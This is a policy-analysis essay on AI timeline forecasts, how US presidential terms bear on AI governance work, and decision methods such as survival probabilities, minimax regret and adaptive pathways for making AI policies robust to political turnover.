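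OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 falls in the same range. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a more cautious estimate, a slightly under 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, though this is almost double its earlier estimate.

Forecasting platforms have tended to give later dates, and RAND's 2026 review found that prediction markets implied dates in the 2030s. Part of the gap comes from how advanced AI is defined. The best-known question on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, requires a system that could also assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware. A government worried about automated hacking would need to act well before such a system exists.

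The latest date is 2050, the median forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The figure comes from *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Futures Project** | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | 2027 |
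| **OpenAI** | October 2025, repeated in September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| **Prediction markets, in RAND's review** | 2026 | General AI, under various definitions | 2030s |
| **LEAP panel** | April to May 2026 | AI outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (median) |

These forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. A company could automate its own research in 2028 and still take years to build systems that beat leading experts at most office work, though the AI Futures Project expects the second step to follow fairly quickly.

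Recent progress is some evidence against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the LEAP panel now expects a larger impact from AI by 2040 than it did nine months earlier.

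Forecasts of advanced AI can change substantially between elections. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a milestone called Automated Coder from late 2029, in the next president's term, to mid-2028, in Trump's. The change took place over three months. A company reaches the milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

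Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its forecasters find this more informative than guessing the size of a slowdown. But a planner who hopes the next government will slow AI down can't treat the forecast as the date advanced AI will arrive under that government.

### The chance of arrival in this presidential term

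Trump's term has about 2.13 years left on 5 December 2026. If a forecaster's median for advanced AI is *m* years away, and the chance of it arriving in the next year stays constant until it arrives, then the chance that it hasn't arrived halves every *m* years. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is therefore 1 − 2^(−t/m).

With a median of five years, the chance that advanced AI arrives before 20 January 2029 is 1 − 2^(−2.13/5), or about 26%. Replacing 2.13 with 6.13 gives the chance that it arrives before the next president's term ends in January 2033.

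| Median | Before 20 January 2029 | In the following term | After 20 January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 years** | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| **5 years** | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| **10 years** | 14% | 21% | 65% |

(The middle row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Even someone with a two-year median should expect a nearly one in two chance that advanced AI arrives after Trump has left office. Someone with a ten-year median should still expect about a one in seven chance that it arrives while he is in charge, which is high enough to deserve some preparation.

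The weak point is the assumption that every moment is equally likely, which puts a lot of probability in the near future. A forecaster might instead believe that some necessary step, such as building larger data centres, will take at least two years. If the chance is zero for two years and constant afterwards, with the same five-year median, the chance of arrival before January 2029 falls from 26% to about 3%. The assumption can also make the estimate too low. Someone who is fairly confident of 2027 should put the chance well above 52%. A median is therefore not enough, and it is better to ask forecasters directly for the probability that advanced AI arrives before a given handover.

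### Three ways to time the work

Each row of the table suggests a different use of a planner's time.

If advanced AI arrives in 2027, Trump and the Congress elected in November 2026 will make the main government decisions about it, which is a reason to work with the people in office. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. But the people in office now disagree with each other. The White House, which controls the agencies, prefers voluntary schemes, while Democrats, who will control the committees, want mandatory testing. A group that becomes too close to one side may lose the other's support, and anything it gets from the White House alone will probably be easy to revoke.

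Someone whose median forecast for advanced AI is ten years away should expect two or more further presidential elections before it arrives. The better choice for them is to build things that outlast current officeholders, such as statutes, trained staff and state laws, though most of these take time, as earlier cases show.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| **Trump's order on pre-release testing to a finished framework** | 2 months |
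| **US institute's announcement to its first testing agreements** | 9 months |
| **Biden's order on compute reporting to a draft rule** | Over 10 months, and no final rule |
| **South Korea's AI act, from passage to entry into force** | 13 months |
| **Illinois's audit law, from signature to the first audits** | About 18 months |
| **EU AI Act, from proposal to passage** | Over 3 years |

The figure for the EU AI Act comes from CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, which warns that rules can take years to make while the technology changes in months. If Congress passed an audit law in July 2027 with the same delay as Illinois's, the first audits would begin in January 2029, just as a new president took office. That is probably too late if advanced AI arrives soon, and if it arrives later, a new president hostile to the law would inherit it before anyone had relied on it.

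Divided government could make AI policy more durable. Any AI law that passes in 2027 or 2028 will almost certainly need Trump's signature and some Republican votes, so both parties will have helped pass it. Such a law is harder to get than an executive order, but the next president would have less reason to see it as the other party's policy.

Planners can also write detailed proposals now and wait for a government that wants them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, thinks AI will be the top issue of the 2028 presidential election, but that it may not yet be clear which particular AI issues will matter (Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*). OpenAI has an interest in shaping that debate. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, finds that the front-runners have already taken clearly different positions.

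A proposal for the 2028 US presidential election needs to be ready well before the handover in January 2029. The Republicans put their promise to cancel Biden's AI order in their platform six months before Trump took office, so mid-2028 is a sensible deadline. A party that wins may still not carry out the proposal. In Britain, Labour won an election after promising an AI law but has not kept that promise.

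These strategies compete for the same few experts, but they overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. A draft law on AI testing could go into a must-pass bill in 2027, be ready after a crisis in 2028, or wait for a new president in 2029. Writing that draft seems the best first step for a planner who is unsure about timelines, because it takes little work and is useful in all three cases. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive in 2027 should focus much more on the people now in office, since even a weak agreement this winter would be worth more to them than a strong law in 2029.

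### Could AI change the dates that matter?

However, the electoral calendar may stop being a good guide once AI is powerful enough. A serious incident could unexpectedly create a political opportunity, as Mythos did in April 2026. Companies may also make the important decisions. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, it will have that system during the presidential primaries, eight months before the election. How OpenAI chooses to use it could matter more than the election result.

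AI could also affect the elections themselves. The data-centre votes suggest that it can already be the main issue in some local campaigns. CFG raises the more worrying possibility that a small group could stage a coup, even in an established democracy, using AI workers built to be loyal only to them. After such a coup, it would hardly matter which policies had been designed to survive a normal change of president.

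These are good reasons to add other dates to the calendar, such as planned model releases and the completion of very large data centres, but weaker reasons to ignore the election dates. The US Constitution fixes the end of the president's term, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. The country held its presidential elections on time during the Civil War and the Second World War. A planner can be much more confident that Trump's term will end on 20 January 2029 than about what AI will be able to do by then.

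## How can political turnover be built into a robustness screen?

Planners can include turnover in an analysis without knowing who will win. The simplest of the four main methods adds one variable to the scenario matrix and takes an afternoon, while the most elaborate runs thousands of simulated futures. For most AI governance goals, it is probably enough to give each policy a survival probability and check how much that probability could change before planners would choose a different policy.

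### Adding a "who governs" axis

A planner starts with the usual two-by-two matrix of futures, such as AI timelines crossed with the difficulty of alignment. They then add a third variable, which is how those in power when advanced AI arrives view the policy. With three possible views, the four original futures become twelve. For each one, the planner writes down what would remain of the policy.

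A government's attitude toward AI governance is a better variable for the screen than its party. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and later signed his own order on testing, so a column headed "Republican president" would have needed different entries for 2025 and 2026.

The table below leaves out the technical variables. Its entries are judgements based on what happened to similar policies between 2023 and 2026.

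| Policy | Government supports it | Government has lost interest | Government wants to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting by executive order** | Works | Agencies miss deadlines | Ends in a day |
| **Reporting by statute** | Works | Threshold goes out of date | Stays law but may go unenforced |
| **Testing office with no statute** | Works | Loses staff and leaders | Closes or changes mission |
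| **Published test methods** | Work and improve | Stay usable for a while | Stay usable for a while |

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) suggests a way to use such a table. It looked for the point at which the public rules of five Western Australian universities stopped giving an accountable answer. The rules gave an accountable answer in 16 of 25 cases where AI assisted a person, in 4 of 25 where a person delegated a task to it, and in none where it acted autonomously. Poudyal varied only what the AI did. A planner could instead hold the technology fixed, make the government steadily more hostile, and note the point at which each policy fails. A small testing office could fail under a government that has merely lost interest, while an executive order would probably survive in a weakened form until someone wanted to end it.

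This method requires no probabilities, but that makes it less informative for planners. A strict screen would reject nearly every policy, as it would whenever a scenario with a hostile government is added. The table also gives a hostile successor the same weight whether one is almost certain or very unlikely.

### Weighting each goal by its survival probability

Suppose for now that only a new government would end a policy. Two things then have to happen: power changes hands, and the new government reverses the policy. The chance of surviving one election is

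survival = 1 − (chance of turnover × chance of reversal given turnover).

With a 50% chance of turnover and a 70% chance of reversal after it, survival is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%.

Governments also reverse their own policies, so a fuller version subtracts a second term:

survival = 1 − (chance of turnover × chance of reversal given turnover) − (chance of no turnover × chance of reversal without it).

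If a government that stays in power has a 20% chance of reversing the policy, the policy's chance of survival falls to 1 − 0.35 − 0.10, or 55%. Over two presidential terms, it falls to about 30%, assuming the chances are the same in each term and independent.

The planner then multiplies each policy's usefulness in a given future by its chance of surviving until then.

### A worked example

Suppose officials want AI developers to report large training runs. They can use an executive order, which is quick and can be strict, or a statute, which takes longer and has weaker terms because Congress must agree to them. The numbers in this example are invented.

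| | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive order** | 10 | 8 |
| **Statute** | 7 | 7 |

The order is better in both columns, so a planner who considered only usefulness would choose it regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

Now suppose that power is certain to change hands before the late case but not before the early one. The new government has a 0.7 chance of reversing the order and a 0.1 chance of reversing the statute. The order's late value falls to 8 × 0.3, or 2.4, and the statute's to 7 × 0.9, or 6.3.

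The planner can compare the two by their regret. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines regret as the gap between a strategy's performance in a given future and that of the best available strategy in the same future.

| | Value if soon | Value if late | Regret if soon | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive order** | 10 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
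| **Statute** | 7 | 6.3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A planner who uses the minimax regret rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which in this case is the statute. The planner can apply the rule without estimating the probability that advanced AI comes soon.

A planner who is willing to state that probability, *p*, can compare expected values instead. The order is worth 10*p* + 2.4(1 − *p*) and the statute 7*p* + 6.3(1 − *p*). The order is better when 3*p* is greater than 3.9(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 57%, so a planner with short enough timelines should still choose the order.

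The choice also depends on the order's 30% chance of survival. If that chance is *s*, the order's regret in the late case is 6.3 − 8*s*, which drops below 3 once *s* passes about 0.41. The planner therefore only needs to judge whether the order's chance of survival is above or below about 41%.

Two other assumptions matter about as much. The first is that turnover is certain. If its chance is only 50%, the late values become 5.2 for the order and 6.65 for the statute, and the order has the smaller maximum regret. With these reversal chances, the statute has the smaller maximum regret only if the chance of turnover is above about 82%. The second assumption is that a reversed policy is worthless. If a reversed policy left behind more than 1.5 points of value, perhaps because companies continued the record-keeping they had learned, the order would again have the smaller maximum regret.

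Lempert and colleagues also warn against relying on minimax regret alone. It can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster. In this example, the order's regret of 3.9 counts in full even if the late case has only a 1% chance. Members of a group can also manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures. Lempert and colleagues use regret mainly to search for strategies that do fairly well across many futures and to find where those strategies fail.

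### Searching many futures for the ones where a plan fails

Robust decision making, the RAND method, automates that search. Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the assumptions that would make it fail. For the reporting policy, the steps would be:

1. **Set out the decision.** Analysts list the policies on offer, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. The uncertainties would include when advanced AI arrives, whether power changes hands, and what a new government wants.
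2. **Generate cases.** A computer works out how each policy does under hundreds, thousands or even millions of combinations of assumptions.
3. **Find the failures.** Statistical software looks for the few conditions that the bad cases have in common.
4. **Compare and revise.** Analysts change the plan to deal with those conditions, weigh the cost and run the cases again.

RAND used the method on a question that depended on what future politicians would do. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so in 2002 Congress guaranteed insurers against losses from very large attacks. When the programme came up for renewal in 2007, members of Congress wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money. That depended partly on how much a later Congress would pay uninsured owners.

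The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay nothing toward uninsured losses, and concluded that the programme would be expensive. RAND varied the payment from 0% to 100% of those losses, along with 16 other uncertain factors. Only the size of the payment and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses made much difference. RAND found that the programme saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both, and Congress renewed it. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment above zero.

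The two agencies had no way to represent uncertainty about future Congresses, so they assumed a single, unlikely political outcome. Leaving survival out of a robustness screen is a similar mistake.

A small version of the search fits on a spreadsheet. Take the reporting example, keep the statute's chance of reversal at 10%, and vary both the chance of turnover and the order's chance of reversal from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. This gives 121 combinations. The order has a larger maximum regret than the statute in only 15 of them, and in all 15 both chances are at least 60%. A planner who is relying on regret could therefore choose the order unless turnover and reversal both look likely. (This doesn't mean that the order has a 12% chance of being the wrong choice, because the combinations aren't equally likely.)

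Analysts can also include politics in the simulation. *The effect of near-term policy choices on long-term greenhouse gas transformation pathways* (Isley, Lempert and colleagues, 2015) does this for carbon pricing. In the model, companies invest in cleaner technology, gain or lose market share, and lobby for stricter or looser rules. Emissions fell faster when the government returned the carbon revenue to companies in proportion to their market share, because this gave some of them a reason to defend the policy.

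According to an earlier RAND technical report on the model, politicians have a brief window to design a policy before it develops beyond their control. The report draws on Patashnik's work on why some reforms last. A model like this derives a policy's chance of lasting from the policy's design, so the planner doesn't have to supply that chance as an input. Nobody appears to have built an equivalent for AI policy. One could start with auditors, who would earn money from an audit law and might lobby to keep it.

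### Preparing to switch

A plan can also do better if it includes instructions for changing course. RAND tested a Californian water agency's long-term plan in 200 simulated futures, and the plan missed its cost goal in about 120. RAND then kept the same first steps but had the agency check every five years whether demand was outrunning supply, and act if the gap grew too large. The number of failures fell to about 30.

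Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe a fuller method, which they developed partly at the Dutch water institute Deltares and tried out on the Rhine delta. They include political change among the uncertainties. A planner using their method would:

1. Set an objective and a minimum standard for meeting it.
2. Estimate each action's "sell-by date", when it will no longer meet the standard. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, but possibly 40 or 60.
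3. Draw the actions as lines on something like a metro map, with stations where it is possible to change from one action to another.
4. Compare the routes by cost, results and side effects, and choose the first actions.
5. Choose signposts to watch, and set a trigger for each one that starts a prepared switch.

In their illustrative map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. A planner who then moves to action B would have to switch again within about five years, while actions A and D would last the full century in every scenario.

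An executive order reaches its sell-by date when a president who opposes it takes office. For Trump's 2026 order on testing, that could be 20 January 2029. The table lists possible signposts for the reporting order in the example.

| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidates' promises** | A likely winner promises to revoke the order | Supporters try to attach a finished draft statute to a must-pass bill |
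| **Staff in the responsible office** | The top job stays empty for three months | Remaining staff publish their methods and find a partner institute |
| **Election result** | An opponent of the order wins | Supporters ask friendly states to adopt the reporting duty |
| **New AI models** | A model alarms the new government | Supporters offer it a version it can call its own |

The trigger has to come early enough for the switch to work. A planner who waits for the result of the 2028 US election will have less than 11 weeks before the handover, which is rarely enough to pass a law. A promise in a party platform would give more warning.

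Signposts predate the pathways method. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar has planners choose signposts for a plan's load-bearing assumptions. They also choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For the reporting order, winning a supporter in the other party would be a shaping action, and drafting a state law would be a hedging action.

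In the worked example, officials could issue the order now and keep working on the statute. Suppose they have a 60% chance of passing the statute before power changes hands. If advanced AI comes soon, they still get the full 10 points. If it comes late, they can expect 0.6 × 6.3 + 0.4 × 2.4, or about 4.7 points. Their largest regret is then about 1.6, well below that of either policy alone. The comparison slightly understates the advantage of combining the two, because it assumes that Congress would certainly have passed the statute if officials had started with it.

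Opponents can read a political pathway and respond to it, a problem that water planners mostly avoid. If supporters announce that they will rush a law through before a hostile president takes office, they may give that president a reason to attack it.

### Could a later government misuse the policy?

A policy can survive turnover and still do harm if the next government uses it for another purpose. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this for governments that use AI to help make their own administrative decisions. He doesn't model the oversight of AI developers, but some of the same dangers could arise there. His model has three stages:

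1. **Safeguards.** Legislators and agencies set up protections that are slow to change, such as limits on who can use the review system and ways to challenge its decisions.
2. **Adoption.** Under pressure to save money and time, agencies introduce AI-assisted review. They decide how many decisions it will cover and how far to standardise its rules.
3. **Inheritance.** A new government takes over, and there is some chance that it wants to weaken democratic checks. It can break the rules openly, or it can keep redrafting an action until it passes review.

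In the basic version of the model, the chance that redrafting succeeds is 1 − e^−(μ + η*xs*). Here *x* is the share of decisions that go through the system, and *s* is how standardised its rules are. The baseline vulnerability is μ, and η, which depends on the safeguards, measures how much *x* and *s* add to it. With invented values of 0.1 for μ, 2 for η and 0.5 for *s*, extending the system from 20% to 50% of decisions raises the chance that redrafting succeeds from 26% to 45%.

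In Peterson's model, a hostile successor becomes likely to find some harmful action that passes review once the system exceeds a certain scale. In the example, the chance reaches 50% when the system covers about 59% of decisions.

Standardisation can reduce risk at first, because clear rules and records make open abuse easier to catch. Over time this benefit shrinks, and stable rules make it easier for insiders to learn what they can get away with, so risk can increase later.

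Temporary pressure to modernise can also do lasting damage. If an agency expands the system faster than its safeguards, the system can grow past the dangerous scale. A later democratic government may then repair only part of it because rebuilding it is expensive.

These results follow from Peterson's assumptions, and he has not yet tested them on real governments. He accepts that the second result could disappear if clearer rules quickly reduced the number of legally doubtful cases. But he usefully distinguishes records that help courts and legislators, which only reduce risk in the model, from standard rules that insiders can learn, which only increase it. He recommends limiting who can see the system's feedback, separating the people who evaluate an action from those who carry it out, and making bad decisions quick to reverse.

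Secrecy is unlikely to solve this problem for AI oversight. The threshold in Trump's testing scheme is classified, but a future administration could still study it and use the scheme against a developer it disliked.

A planner can include misuse in the screen as a loss that applies only if the policy survives. Suppose the expected loss is 2 points for either version of the reporting policy in the late case. The statute is then worth 0.9 × (7 − 2), or 4.5, and the order is worth 0.3 × (8 − 2), or 1.8. The order's regret falls from 3.9 to 2.7, which is now lower than the statute's 3. Misuse lowers the statute's value more because the statute is more likely to survive until a successor can misuse it.

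### Objections

Planners would have to invent the probabilities of survival, and a number like 0.7 looks more reliable than it is. But leaving survival out amounts to assuming a probability of 100%, which is usually a worse guess. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. A planner can take a range from the record of past agencies and executive orders and compare it with the probability at which the conclusion changes.

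If the order's survival probability is between 20% and 35%, the statute does better on regret throughout the range. If the range is 30% to 60%, it includes the break-even point of 41%, and the planner needs to learn more before choosing. A range is often enough, which largely resolves the conflict between survival probabilities and robustness methods. Using a range also fits the purpose of those methods, which *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes as improving decisions rather than predictions.

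Planners could still choose probabilities that favour the policy they already like. Poudyal fixed his scoring rules before he judged any cases, and planners could likewise fix their probabilities in advance.

Planners may fairly object that a "who governs" axis adds too many scenarios, since it triples the size of the matrix. A survival probability adds only one number per policy and no new scenarios. A large simulation can also have a simple result. RAND's insurance study reduced 17 uncertain factors to the two that mattered most. Lempert and colleagues think it is worse to leave out an important future than to include an implausible one, since analysts can discard the implausible one later.

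An analysis of turnover can also look partisan. It helps to leave out party names and to ask the same questions about policies that the planner would be glad to see end. For a distant election, assuming a 50% chance of turnover is crude but treats both parties alike. Planners can't avoid the problem completely. In the summer of 2024, any honest planner would have estimated a high chance that Biden's AI order would be reversed if the Republicans won.

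The hardest objection to answer is that technical and political change may be correlated. Multiplying a policy's usefulness by its chance of survival works only if the two are independent, and the return of pre-release testing in 2026 suggests that they aren't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy is worth 14 points in futures with dangerous models and 2 in quiet ones. The two kinds of future are equally likely, and the policy has a 50% chance of surviving overall. If its chance of survival is the same in both, the policy is worth 4 points on average.

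If danger makes officials keep the policy, so that it survives 70% of the time in dangerous futures and 30% of the time in quiet ones, its value rises to 5.2. But companies with the most powerful models may have the most money to lobby against the policy, and if that reverses the two survival rates, the policy's value falls to 2.8. The average chance of survival is 50% in all three cases, so a planner should estimate survival separately for the futures in which the policy matters most.
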